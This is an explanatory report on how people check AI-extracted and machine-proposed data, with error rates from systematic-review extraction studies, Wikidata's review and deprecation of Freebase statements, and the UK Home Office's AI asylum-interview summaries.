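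Lee and colleagues point out that users get no visible sign that a fact is missing when the software hasn't retrieved it and they don't know it themselves. For instance, grapefruit can raise blood levels of some statins, a common type of heart medicine. FoodAtlas records what foods contain and how chemicals correlate with diseases, but it has no relationship type for interactions between foods and medicines. If VArify recommended grapefruit to heart patients, a food scientist who didn't know about the interaction could check every link on the screen and find nothing wrong.

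## Data extraction for systematic reviews: checking everything or only the doubtful values

In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies they can find on one question, such as whether counselling prevents heart disease, and combine the results. Someone has to copy the relevant facts from each paper into a table, including who took part, which treatment each group received and how many people improved. A mistake in the table can carry through to the review's conclusions, which doctors may act on, so reviewers had established ways of checking each other's extraction long before AI could extract data.

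### Why two people extract the same data

In dual extraction, two people read the same paper separately, fill in the same form and compare their answers, going back to the paper where they differ. Cochrane, an international organisation that sets standards for medical reviews, requires this for data on outcomes and strongly recommends it for everything else. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* describes a typical arrangement in orthopaedics. Two medical students extracted the data independently and settled their differences, then a trainee surgeon checked the result.

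In a less laborious method, one person extracts the data and a second checks it against the paper. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025), a talk by a Cochrane researcher, collects error rates from earlier research on all three methods.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One person | 34–36% |
| One person, checked by a second | 16–24% |
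| Two people independently | 14–16% |

On these figures, the second person's check removes between 30% and 55% of the errors. This estimate is rough because the ranges come from several studies, but it suggests that people miss many errors when checking a colleague's work too.

In dual extraction, neither person sees the other's answer first, so neither can anchor on it. But dual extraction can't expose a mistake that both people make.

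### An AI as the first extractor

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025), Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues tested replacing the first of the two people with an AI. The test covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies, in six reviews already under way. RTI International, a US research institute, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) paid for the work.

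For each study, one team worked in the usual way: one person extracted the data and a colleague checked it for accuracy and completeness. In the other team, someone wrote prompts for Claude, Anthropic's language model, and a person checked Claude's answers in the same way. This team used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all several generations old.

Adjudicators then compared the two sets of data without knowing which team had produced which. One looked for differences, checked them against the paper and rated how serious each error was. A second reviewed all the disagreements, and a third settled the cases where the first two differed. They called an error major if it could lead to a wrong conclusion.

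| After the human check | Claude extracted first | A person extracted first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The difference in major errors could easily be due to chance. The difference in wrong data is larger than the published margins of error, but those margins seem to treat all 9,341 items as independent, even though they came from only 63 studies. Error rates varied more between reviews than between methods. In early results that Gartlehner (2024) presented in a talk with the same title, the AI-assisted team's data were wrong 5.5% of the time in one review and 13.6% in another.

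The median saving was 41 minutes per study, or about a third. Savings varied a lot, and in a review of nerve blocks for pain after surgery, the AI-assisted team seems to have taken longer (85 minutes instead of 60). Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble tracking time consistently.

Both methods left many errors. The average study had 148 items, so a major error rate of 2.5% means nearly four major errors per study after someone had checked the data.

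### How much the check contributed

The published results don't include Claude's error rate before the human check, so they can't show what share of its errors the reviewers caught. In an earlier test on ten reports of drug trials, Claude 2 got 6 of 160 items wrong with no human check, a lower error rate than the checked data had in the six reviews. Gartlehner (2024) notes that such trials tend to be well written and clearly reported, so the error rates depend as much on the papers as on the reviewers.

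Still, the checked AI data were at least as good as the human-only data, and there are some plausible reasons for this. The people checking worked on systematic reviews, unlike the crowd workers who missed most of the rule errors in emissions tables. They also had a defined list of items. Gartlehner recommends defining each item precisely. In his example, the number of women in a trial is defined as a count and a percentage to one decimal place for every treatment group. A reviewer with this definition knows what a complete answer looks like and can notice if a group is missing.

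Even with definitions, some values are hard to find in the paper. In one example from the talk, the paper gave only the size of a placebo group and the percentage of men, and Claude calculated that 17 (40.5%) were women. A reviewer who searched the paper for "40.5%" would find nothing and might reject a correct answer, so the screen should show the calculation.

Vague definitions caused some disagreements in which neither team was wrong. For example, one team might report results for everyone assigned to a treatment, while the other counted only those who had followed it as planned. The two methods disagreed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%. If the adjudicators found errors only among the disagreements, then the teams differed without either being wrong on at least 2.8% of items, or about 260. *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction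 (2025)* reports that people also disagreed about whether an AI's extraction was correct, most often on the ambiguous description of a study's population.

The adjudicators went back to the papers to settle differences. If both teams made the same error, it would apparently have counted as correct, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher than 9% and 11%.

The comparison also leaves out the most reliable traditional method, in which two people extract data independently, as Cochrane requires for outcomes. Both teams used one extractor and one checker, so the study supports replacing the human extractor with AI, but it doesn't show that a checked AI matches two people working independently.

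Fabricated data was the only type of error more common with Claude, at roughly 75 items compared with 47. A person had looked at these invented values and let them through. Missed data was the largest problem for both teams and is probably the hardest to check. If Claude returns "not reported", the reviewer has no passage to compare and may need to read the whole paper to confirm it.

### A value, its text, its page and its section

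A reviewer can check a value faster if the software shows where it came from. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that the drug companies Bayer and Roche each built to do this for old reports on animal experiments. The companies want to reuse data from untreated animals in past experiments so that new experiments need fewer animals. To choose comparable animals, they need details that often appear only in the report's text, such as whether the animals had fasted before a blood test.

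For each field, the software returns the value, the exact text on which the model based it, the page number and the name of the section. With these, a curator can tell two kinds of error apart:

- **Wrong source:** the model answered from a section that didn't contain the information. This sometimes happened because the software had dropped the title page, which had the name of the test facility.
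- **Wrong reading:** the model found the right section but misunderstood it. For example, a report might list anaesthetics together with the drugs used to kill the animals, and the model would confuse them.

The two errors need different repairs. Curators dealt with a wrong source by fixing how the software prepared the document or by making the task more specific. They rewrote the instructions, with help from experts in the field, when the software had misread the right source. They then reran the extraction and repeated the process. A correction could therefore improve the answers for every later report, whereas in the food-science tool VArify it changed only one user's answer.

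Readers can also spot some errors immediately when the exact text appears beside the answer. For example, when a report mentioned "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" without naming a supplier, the model gave Mauritius as the supplier.

Bayer's experts took 25 minutes to extract 44 fields from one report by hand, and the software took 1.6 minutes. The 1.6 minutes covers only the extraction. If a reviewer spent ten seconds checking each field, that would add more than seven minutes.

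Average precision, the share of returned values that were right, was 96.2% across Bayer's 44 fields. For the method of anaesthesia it was 32.5%, so about two thirds of the values were wrong or had no counterpart in the experts' data. Yet Bayer's rules for merging the results with its existing database accepted every extracted value for fields the database lacked, including anaesthesia. A rule based on each field's measured precision would have sent the anaesthesia values to a person to check.

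Some of the scores may also be too generous. A language model graded the answers and counted partial matches as correct, such as "oral" where the expert had written "oral gavage" (feeding through a tube). Curators also seem to have seen the model's output while deciding at least some of the reference values. In the experiment on labelling conversations, showing people suggestions had made GPT-4 look much better.

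AIDE, a free program for systematic reviewers, requires a researcher to approve or change each extracted value. Its developers, Schroeder, Jaldi and Zhang, describe it in *Large Language Models with Human-In-The-Loop Validation for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025). When testing the models, they prompted them to give a page number with each answer.

A page number is most useful for facts a paper states. In a test on 112 studies of virtual characters in education, Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly matched a human coder on 83% of stated facts, such as the number of participants. It matched on only 65% of categories the coder had to work out, such as whether a character acted as a coach or an information source. To check a category, the reviewer has to read the description and apply the review's definition. The test measured how well the models agreed with a person, so it doesn't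 show how many errors researchers catch when they have to approve every value.

### When the evidence changes between runs

Elicit, a commercial research assistant, gives a supporting quote and a short explanation with each value it extracts. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, tested it on papers from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. They refined each question on eight papers, aiming for correct answers on at least seven, and succeeded with 70 of 90 questions. On eight new papers, only 48 of those 70 questions met the same standard.

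The researchers then asked the same questions about the same papers from a different account. Of 536 values, 476 (89%) matched exactly, but only 200 quotes (37%) and 158 explanations (30%) did. The abstract says 46% of quotes matched, but that appears to be the share that differed.

The review software should save the passage the reviewer saw along with the decision. Someone who reruns the extraction months later to see why a reviewer approved a value may get a different quote, which may support the value equally well but which the reviewer never saw.

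Elicit changed its algorithm during the project and moved every user to a "high accuracy" mode. The number of values without a quote fell from 72 to two. Accuracy also fell, from 86.6% to 82.1%, although chance could just barely explain the drop. Reviewers would have had more evidence to check but no better values, and any accuracy figure they had measured before the change would have been out of date.

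The repeated runs also show that running the same program twice is a poor substitute for a second person. The first run was 86.6% accurate, with about 72 wrong values. The second run gave a different answer for only about 16 of them, so a reviewer who checked only disagreements would have missed 78% of the errors. The new algorithm gave a different answer for about 34 of the 72. Two different systems therefore seem to make a better pair than one system run twice, but the reviewer would still miss about half of the errors.

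Asking an AI to check the extraction hasn't worked well either, at least with an older model. Stewart-Evans (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught few of the errors planted in extracted data. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction (2026)* describes a planned test of whether the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 can correct its own mistakes, but has no results yet.

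Lagisz and colleagues recommend keeping a human extractor and using Elicit as the second, with a third reviewer to settle differences. The human extractor wouldn't see Elicit's answers and so couldn't be influenced by them. In their study, comparing the two sets of answers exposed eight human errors in data that a second researcher had already extracted or checked. This arrangement saves less time than the RTI one, because a person still has to extract everything.

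### Sending only the doubtful values to a person

Confidence routing saves time by accepting some values without a check. The software gives each value a confidence score. It accepts values above an upper threshold, sends those in the middle to a reviewer, and hides those below a lower threshold so that a person fills in the field without seeing the AI's suggestion.

Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues at Evidence Prime, a Polish company that makes software for systematic reviews, tested this in *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, a study for the ISPOR Europe 2026 conference on health economics. They chose thresholds for each field using one set of data, then tried them on 272 other fields. The software accepted 116 values, of which 95.7% were right, sent 154 for checking and hid two. The researchers report an overall accuracy of 98.2%.

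The researchers replayed old extraction tasks without human reviewers and used the known right answers to represent "perfect human correction". The arithmetic shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

Accuracy of 95.7% on the 116 accepted values means that 111 were right and five were wrong. Overall accuracy of 98.2% means that 267 of the 272 fields were right, so there were only five errors in total. All five were therefore among the accepted values, and the other 156 fields must have ended up correct.

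The published figures for effort also reveal how many errors the reviewers would have had to catch. Nowak and colleagues count entering a value by hand as 1 unit of work. Checking a right value costs 0.25 and checking and correcting a wrong one costs 1.25. The average was 0.248 units per field, or about 67.5 in total. Subtracting the two hidden fields and the basic cost of checking 154 values leaves the extra work of making corrections, at 1 unit each:

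67.5 − 2 − (154 × 0.25) = 27

About 27 of the 154 values sent for checking were therefore wrong. Routing took 33.2% less effort than checking everything, so checking everything would have taken about 101 units. The 272 checks themselves account for 68 of those units, and the remaining 33 imply 33 wrong values in total.

| Route | Fields | Wrong AI values (calculated) | Errors left after perfect checking |
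|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 116 | 5 | 5 |
| Checked by a person | 154 | 27 | 0 |
| Hidden and entered by hand | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 272 | 33 | 5 |

### If reviewers miss some of the errors

Suppose the reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong values they see and correct each of those properly. They leave the right values alone and make no mistakes when entering a value by hand. The number of errors left is then:

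5 + 27 × (1 − d)

If a person checked all 272 fields, it would be 33 × (1 − d). The table compares the two.

| Detection rate | Errors left with routing | Accuracy with routing | Errors left if a person checks everything | Accuracy if a person checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 98.2% | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 10.4 | 96.2% | 6.6 | 97.6% |
| 60% | 15.8 | 94.2% | 13.2 | 95.1% |
| 40% | 21.2 | 92.2% | 19.8 | 92.7% |

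At 80%, close to the calculated rate for people who saw retrieved passages in the CSIRO experiment, routing leaves twice as many errors as the published figure implies. At 40%, the rate with AI explanations, it leaves four times as many. Comparing the 98.2% with the 91.0% accuracy in the RTI study therefore doesn't show that routing works better, because the RTI figure includes the mistakes of the real people who did the checking.

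The table also supports routing, because the worse people are at checking, the less an organisation gains by making them check everything. At a detection rate of 40%, checking the other 118 fields removes only one or two more errors. If reviewers used the time they saved to check the doubtful values more carefully, and their detection rate rose from 60% to 70%, routing would leave 13.1 errors, slightly fewer than checking everything at 60%. Nobody has tested whether routing raises the detection rate in this way.

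Reviewers can also replace right values with wrong ones, which strengthens the case for routing only doubtful values to them. A reviewer who checks everything sees 239 right values, compared with 127 under routing. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong values they see, routing leaves fewer errors overall when they wrongly change more than about 3.4% of the right ones.

The effort measure has a flaw, though, because a missed error adds only 0.25 units, the same as a correct value. If reviewers caught 40% of the errors instead of all of them, average effort would fall from 0.248 to 0.189 and the system would look more efficient. An organisation that tracks only its reviewers' time could also mistake missed errors for efficiency.

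The 0.25 figure for checking time is an assumption, and it may be too low. If checking took a quarter as long as extracting, replacing the first person with Claude in the RTI study should have cut the time per study by roughly three quarters. The actual cut was a third, though some of the difference is probably the time people spent on prompts.

These effort figures also explain why the software hid so few values. If a value has a probability *p* of being right, checking it takes 1.25 − *p* units of effort on average, and entering it by hand takes 1. Hiding it therefore saves effort only if *p* is below 25%. At the 32.5% precision of Bayer's anaesthesia field, checking would take 0.925 units, almost as much as manual entry, and reviewers would still see a suggestion that was probably wrong. Once missed errors are counted, it makes sense to hide values even when *p* is well above 25%.

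### Calibration and the values nobody checks

Routing works only if the confidence scores help predict accuracy. A score is calibrated if values scored 90% are right 90% of the time. Nowak and colleagues used the model's raw confidence, which may not be calibrated, but they could still choose useful thresholds. For each field, a developer can take values with known answers, sort them by score and find the lowest score above which 95% are right. That score might be 0.80 for the year of publication and 0.97 for the description of the participants. For the threshold to keep working, the relationship between score and accuracy must stay the same.

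The accuracy of accepted values may change, because a new model can assign its scores differently, as can an old model given papers in an unfamiliar format. The estimate can also be wrong from the start. With five errors in 116 accepted values, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 90% to 98%.

As with the cargo-space figures, a model can also assign high confidence to a real number that measures the wrong thing. For example, it might extract a clearly printed result for the patients who completed their treatment when the review needs the result for everyone assigned to it. Accepting "not reported" automatically is also risky, since missed data was the most common error in the RTI study.

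An organisation could instead decide which values to check by the type of data. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"? (2025)* proposes three levels of automation, depending on how complex a task is and how much harm an error could do. A review might accept publication years automatically and have a person check every outcome, whatever its confidence score. This avoids relying on the score for the most important values, but reviewers spend time checking many easy ones. A review can also combine the two methods by using confidence routing only for the low-risk fields.

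An organisation that accepts values automatically has to check a random sample of them, whatever rule it uses to accept them. Corrections to the doubtful values show only how often the model is wrong on those values, so accuracy on the unchecked ones could get much worse without any reviewer noticing.

The sample also has to be large enough. If 4.3% of accepted values are wrong, as in the ISPOR test, a sample of 20 has about a 42% chance of containing no errors:

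(1 − 0.043)^20 ≈ 0.42

If 4.3% of the values are wrong, a sample needs about 70 values to have a 95% chance of including at least one error, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. A reviewer who catches only 60% of errors would estimate an error rate of 2.6%. For the sampled values, the reviewer should therefore extract the answer from the paper before seeing the AI's answer, as the second person does in dual extraction.

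## Wikidata: approving, correcting and retiring machine-proposed statements

A systematic review team controls its own table and can settle a doubtful value by checking the paper. Wikidata is a public knowledge graph that anyone can edit, so other people can later undo or contradict a correction. A correction there also reaches more people than one in the food-science tool VArify, where a repair lasts for only one answer. Wikipedia articles in many languages display data from Wikidata, and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa have used it.

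### How Wikidata stores a fact

Each person, place or thing in Wikidata has its own page, called an item, with a list of statements. The item for the French novelist Honoré de Balzac has two dates of death. Most sources give 18 August 1850, but a catalogue run by the German National Library gives 19 August. Wikidata's editors have marked the second date as wrong without deleting it. The help page *Help:Deprecation* describes this case. The statement with the wrong date has four parts.

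| Part | In the Balzac example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Honoré de Balzac, date of death, 19 August 1850 | The fact itself, as a triple |
| Qualifier | Reason for deprecated rank: incorrect value | Adds detail to the claim |
| Reference | The German National Library's catalogue | Gives the source of the claim |
| Rank | Deprecated | Controls whether ordinary queries return the value |

The other two ranks are normal, which is the default, and preferred. According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* page, an ordinary query returns the preferred values if there are any, and otherwise the normal ones. It leaves out deprecated values unless the user asks for them. A query for Balzac's date of death therefore returns 18 August, although both dates are still on his page.

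A value can also be another item, as in "Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu", which links a person to a city. The software keeps every earlier version of a page, so any editor can see who changed a statement and undo the change.

Wikidata can list two dates of death for Balzac because it records what sources claim, and sources disagree. A reference can show that the library gives the 19th, but not that Balzac died on that day. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) draws the same distinction for knowledge graphs in general, between what a source claims and what is true.

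### Fourteen million proposals from Freebase

In 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase, its public knowledge graph, and offered the contents to Wikidata. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) describes the transfer. Freebase held about 3 billion facts, but many were duplicates or concerned things that Wikidata doesn't cover. The team could match only 4.56 million of Freebase's 48 million topics to Wikidata items. That left 14 million new statements, enough to enlarge Wikidata by about a fifth.

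Wikidata's editors decided that Freebase's data wasn't good enough to upload automatically. Freebase classed the city of Boston as a person, for example, and gave a small French city a country code. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues also feared that so much new data would overwhelm the volunteers who maintained it. Google therefore built the Primary Sources Tool, an optional add-on that showed the proposed statements in light blue on the Wikidata page they would join. An editor could approve or reject each one with a click, so rejecting took no more effort than approving, unlike in the version of the emissions experiment where people had to type a replacement.

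By January 2016, just over a hundred people had used the tool and made about 90,000 decisions, enough to settle at most about 0.6% of the 14 million statements. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to March 2015. If editors started then, they would have needed about 130 years to finish at the same average rate.

The 90,000 figure combines approvals and rejections, so it gives neither an acceptance rate nor a detection rate.

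### Why editors reviewed so few

The number of proposals explains much of the low coverage. Wikidata had about 6,000 active contributors in mid-2015, so each would have had to review more than 2,300 statements on top of their own editing.

A single statement could also require several decisions. Freebase rarely stored sources, so Google supplied references from Knowledge Vault, its project for extracting facts from the web. For example, when the tool proposed "death metal" as an album's genre, it listed three web pages as references, each with its own approve and reject buttons. The page reloaded after every decision.

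Many of the references were poor, although the web pages generally stated the fact and the fact was generally true. The references included social network pages, shopping reviews and file-sharing sites, which Wikidata's editors don't accept as reliable sources. The team had to block some sites. An editor who knew a proposed fact was true might still have to find a better reference for it.

Some proposals were partly right, which the two buttons didn't allow for. The tool also offered statements that other software had extracted from text about football. In one screenshot, the tool proposes that the Argentine striker Gabriel Batistuta took part in Serie A, the Italian league, which is true. But the qualifiers give the location as Reconquista, the city where he grew up, and the date as 1 February 1969, his birthday. To keep the true part, an editor would have had to approve the whole claim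 and then correct it, or reject it and enter the fact by hand.

Matching Freebase entries to Wikidata items could cause errors that were harder to see. Google matched two entries if they shared at least two links to Wikipedia, which gave 1.15 million matches. Samsung required only one shared link, which gave 4.4 million matches but more mistakes. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues combined the two sets, partly because people would check every statement anyway. But when a wrong match attaches a fact to the wrong item, the reference may still support that fact about the original entity. A reviewer would have to notice that the web page was about something else with a similar name.

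### After the Primary Sources Tool

On Wikidata's project page for the primary sources tool, the football dataset's developers proposed a redesign in response to editors' feedback. When they requested a technical review on Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track their work, they gave no target release date and said the project's grant had already ended. At the end of 2025, ecosyste.ms still listed May 2018 as the date of the last change to the original tool's code.

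Other ways of adding data in bulk now do much of its job. Bots (programs that edit automatically) import records from other databases, and OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program, helps people match table rows to Wikidata items. With these, the person who prepares the data is mainly responsible for checking it, rather than any editor who happens to open the page.

The team behind the Freebase transfer had already begun to move in this direction by using a bot to upload simple facts about people, such as birth dates, that Freebase contributors had reviewed. This resembles the routing used in systematic reviews, except that the team accepted values based on an earlier human check rather than a confidence score.

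### Retiring a value instead of deleting it

Bulk imports can undo corrections, because the source may still contain the error. If an editor deleted 19 August from Balzac's page, the next person to import the German library's catalogue could add it again. The deletion would be in the page's history, but few importers are likely to look there.

A deprecated value stays on the page, where other editors can see that someone has already rejected it. The Primary Sources Tool also recorded rejections, but in its own database, where someone importing the same fact by another method would have had no reason to look.

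Deprecating a value doesn't automatically stop a program from importing it again. Wikidata's query service stores the best-ranked values separately from the full set of statements. A program that checked only those values would find 18 August but not the deprecated 19 August, and could add the wrong date again with a normal rank. An importer has to compare new data with every value, including deprecated ones.

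Correcting an entity-mapping error requires two changes, according to *refers to different subject*, a WikiDP page that displays Wikidata's entry for this reason for deprecation. The editor deprecates the statement, adding a qualifier that names the intended subject, and copies the statement to the correct item. In the invented company notice, an editor would deprecate the claim that Andrés Reyes owns Tern Fuels, name Ana as the intended owner, and add the claim to her item. The deprecated claim remains as a warning to people or programs that might later confuse the two.

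Deprecation is only for values that were never right, or that a source has withdrawn or replaced. If a couple divorce, an editor should add an end date to the marriage statement, because deprecating it would hide a true statement from anyone researching an earlier year.

Editors haven't always followed this system. In an old discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, a developer counted about 50,000 deprecated statements, of which only about 400 gave a reason. More statements gave a reason for deprecation but still had a normal rank. Apparently, some editors had explained why a value was wrong without changing its rank, so ordinary queries could still return it. These figures are probably out of date.

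The display made these mistakes easier to miss. In a request titled *Visually distinguish deprecated statements in Wikidata UI*, a developer complained that statements of every rank looked the same. The current help page describes small icons and colours, with deprecated statements in red and preferred ones in green.

### Automatic checks and copies elsewhere

Wikidata also checks statements against simple rules, known as constraints. One rule might allow only one value for a property, and another might require a person's father to be human. A violation produces a warning but doesn't stop the edit.

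Deprecated values complicate these checks. If a check counted both of Balzac's death dates, it would report a conflict that editors had already resolved, and someone might delete the wrong date to clear the warning. The developers in the Phabricator discussion chose to hide reports about deprecated statements for the time being. A later Phabricator specification also makes checks of an item's type ignore deprecated values. If Wikidata imported Freebase's claim that Boston was a person and an editor then deprecated it, a statement naming Boston as somebody's father should produce a warning, because Boston's page would have no valid statement that it is human.

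Such rules can detect an impossible claim about who someone's father was, but not a wrong date that is plausible. For example, a rule that only checks whether Balzac died after he was born would accept either August 1850 date for his death.

A correction also doesn't update copies that other people have made. The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) describes a project by Wikidata's German developers to convert 30 million entries into vectors, lists of numbers that let AI systems search by meaning. A vector built from a wrong value will keep that error until someone rebuilds it from the corrected page. A company with its own copy of Wikidata has the same problem, and may have left out ranks and qualifiers to save space, in which case it would treat Balzac's two death dates as equally good.

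Copied statements can look like independent evidence. If Wikidata takes a date from one language's Wikipedia and another Wikipedia takes it from Wikidata, three sites will agree because of a single original claim. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how well Wikidata documents an item, therefore doesn't count "imported from Wikimedia project" as a valid reference.

### Software that checks references

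*Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) examined a random fifth of Wikidata and found that about 77% of claims (152 million of 196 million) had at least one reference. Volunteers can't check whether every reference supports its claim.

ProVe, a program from King's Knowledge Graph Lab, automates part of this work. It turns a triple into an ordinary sentence, such as "Honoré de Balzac died on 19 August 1850", and fetches the web page given as the reference. It then selects the most relevant sentences on the page and checks whether they support the claim. On pages with plenty of text, it was right 87.5% of the time about whether the reference supported the claim.

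Suppose 100 of 1,000 references don't support their claims, and ProVe is right 87.5% of the time about both good and bad references. It would flag about 88 of the bad ones and 113 of the good ones. More than half of the 201 flags would be false alarms, but an editor who checked them all would find about 88 bad references, compared with about 20 in 201 references chosen at random.

That assumes editors recognise the bad references once ProVe has flagged them. A peer reviewer of an earlier version of the *ProVe* paper objected that the researchers had never tested the program with the editors it was meant for, and doubted whether using it would take less effort than reading the reference. High accuracy doesn't answer this objection, because an editor who trusts ProVe may stop reading references it marks as supportive.

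ProVe also needs a web page to check a statement against. In the 2021 sample, only about 60% of references gave a web address directly, although many of the others named a source that an editor could look up. If a page wrongly gave Balzac's death as 19 August, ProVe would probably report that the page supported the claim. Finding the error would require comparing the page with other sources.

For claims with no reference, *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) proposes searching the web for documents and having a language model compare them with the claim. This could save editors some searching, but Google's experience with Freebase suggests that many of the pages would be unacceptable as references even though they state the right fact.

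### Edits made with language models

Language models make it easy for one person to produce proposals like those that once came from Google. Someone can ask a chatbot for facts about a company and add them to Wikidata from their own account. The Primary Sources Tool kept proposals separate until an editor approved them, but statements added this way look like any others as soon as the person saves them.

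In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule against using text generated by language models in new or existing articles, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The earlier rule had banned only articles generated from scratch. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that policies vary across other language editions and that German Wikipedia has considered a complete ban.

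These rules govern encyclopedia articles, and Wikidata appears to have no equivalent for statements. No published study seems to measure how many language-model edits Wikidata receives or how many of them are wrong. Wikidata still generally requires information to be verifiable, but someone has to open the reference to enforce this.

Software can help editors decide which changes to inspect. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) presents a language model, meant mainly to detect vandalism, that predicts which Wikidata edits other editors will revert. It learned from past reverts, so it may be poor at finding plausible errors that nobody had noticed. The underlying model was trained on only about 100 of Wikidata's more than 300 languages.

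### Corrections that depend on volunteers

Wikidata keeps a better record of corrections than VArify or the Primary Sources Tool. Anyone can see that editors rejected the date 19 August, why they rejected it and which source gave it, and can reopen the question if new evidence appears.

But the system works only if someone notices each false statement, and Wikidata has grown a lot. In 2015 it had about 12,000 statements for each active contributor. By 2024 it had about 1.5 billion statements, so keeping the same ratio would have required nearly 130,000 active contributors, though not every statement needs regular checking.

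Someone is more likely to notice an error in the item for Balzac, whose life many people have studied, than in the item for the director of a small haulage company. Her item might have one reference and no regular readers, so an error could remain for years without anyone disputing it. Someone who relies on such an item should open the reference, since the absence of corrections may only mean that nobody has looked.

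Wikidata's editors are also reconsidering which items to keep. The weekly summary of 2 March 2026 announced a second round of discussion on a new notability policy, including whether to adopt formal rules on self-promotion. Stricter rules could leave volunteers with fewer obscure items to maintain, but could also exclude some accurate ones.

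## AI summaries and recommendations in the UK Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses one tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on. Officials check the tools' output out of public view, whereas anyone can see how Wikidata's volunteers deal with a false statement they notice. A mistake the officials miss could affect whether someone gets asylum or has to leave the country.

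The transcript of an asylum interview can be 50 pages or longer. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to write a short summary of it for the caseworker deciding the claim. The model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group. The group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against using AI in these decisions.

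### What the pilot tested

The Home Office tried the tool in two decision-making units in 2024, in two eight-week phases. The test group had 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second, and the comparison group had 15 each time. The test group logged 334 cases and the comparison group 95. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. Caseworkers reported their own times. The Home Office chose the two units because they were available, so other units might save more or less.

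Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. 23% of users still said they weren't fully confident in the summaries. That figure seems to come from a survey with 26 respondents, which would make it six people.

The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said the tool saved them little time because of this. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summary gave the right amount of information.

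Removing the faulty summaries protected the claimants, but it meant the pilot couldn't test whether caseworkers catch errors. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion in each group met its quality standard. This is weak evidence of what happens when a summary is wrong, because the specialists had already removed the ones they knew to be faulty. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but this is also weak evidence, since people in other experiments often didn't notice when an AI had misled them.

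The pilot in effect tested the tool together with specialists who read every summary, but caseworkers now use it without that check. The 23-minute figure also appears to exclude the specialists' time.

The Home Office could have tested caseworkers on the 9% of summaries it removed, as an exercise on closed cases. Experts had already identified the errors in them, so it could have counted how many the caseworkers noticed. This would have harmed no claimant, and the errors would have been more realistic than ones made up for an experiment.

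### Why omissions are harder to notice

Suppose a woman says early in her interview that the police questioned her twice, and 30 pages later that they have since asked her sister where she is. If the summary gives the number of times she was questioned as three, the caseworker can search the transcript for "police" and find the mistake. But the police's question to her sister may be the best evidence that they are still looking for her. If the summary leaves that out, the caseworker has no false statement to check and would have to read the whole transcript to notice the omission.

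References to the transcript would help caseworkers catch the false number but not notice that the sister is missing. The Home Office could help them find omissions, as PaperTrail's red cards do for research papers, by shading the parts of the transcript that the summary used. Caseworkers could then concentrate on the rest, but most of it would be unimportant, and reading it would use up some of the time the summary saved.

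Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that summarising an asylum case always means omitting, simplifying and selecting information, and that the effect on decisions is neither transparent nor predictable. Summaries written by people also leave things out, but a caseworker who makes their own notes has read the transcript first and may remember a detail missing from the notes, such as a mention of a sister.

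### From pilot to daily use

Accounts from early 2026 disagree about whether the tool was in use. In January, Open Rights Group expected a full rollout that month. On 20 April, Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament in a written answer that the tool was not yet operational (*Asylum*, Norris 2026). Eight days later he gave two conflicting answers, saying in one that it had become operational on 27 April and in the other that it was "not yet fully operational". The second answer may have been out of date, or he may have meant that some caseworkers didn't have the tool yet.

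Open Rights Group's October report gives April 2026 as the date of the rollout to all asylum caseworkers, which fits the first answer. The Home Office was still defending the tool in October. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The inspector's office wouldn't confirm which topics it was considering.

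### Checks since the rollout

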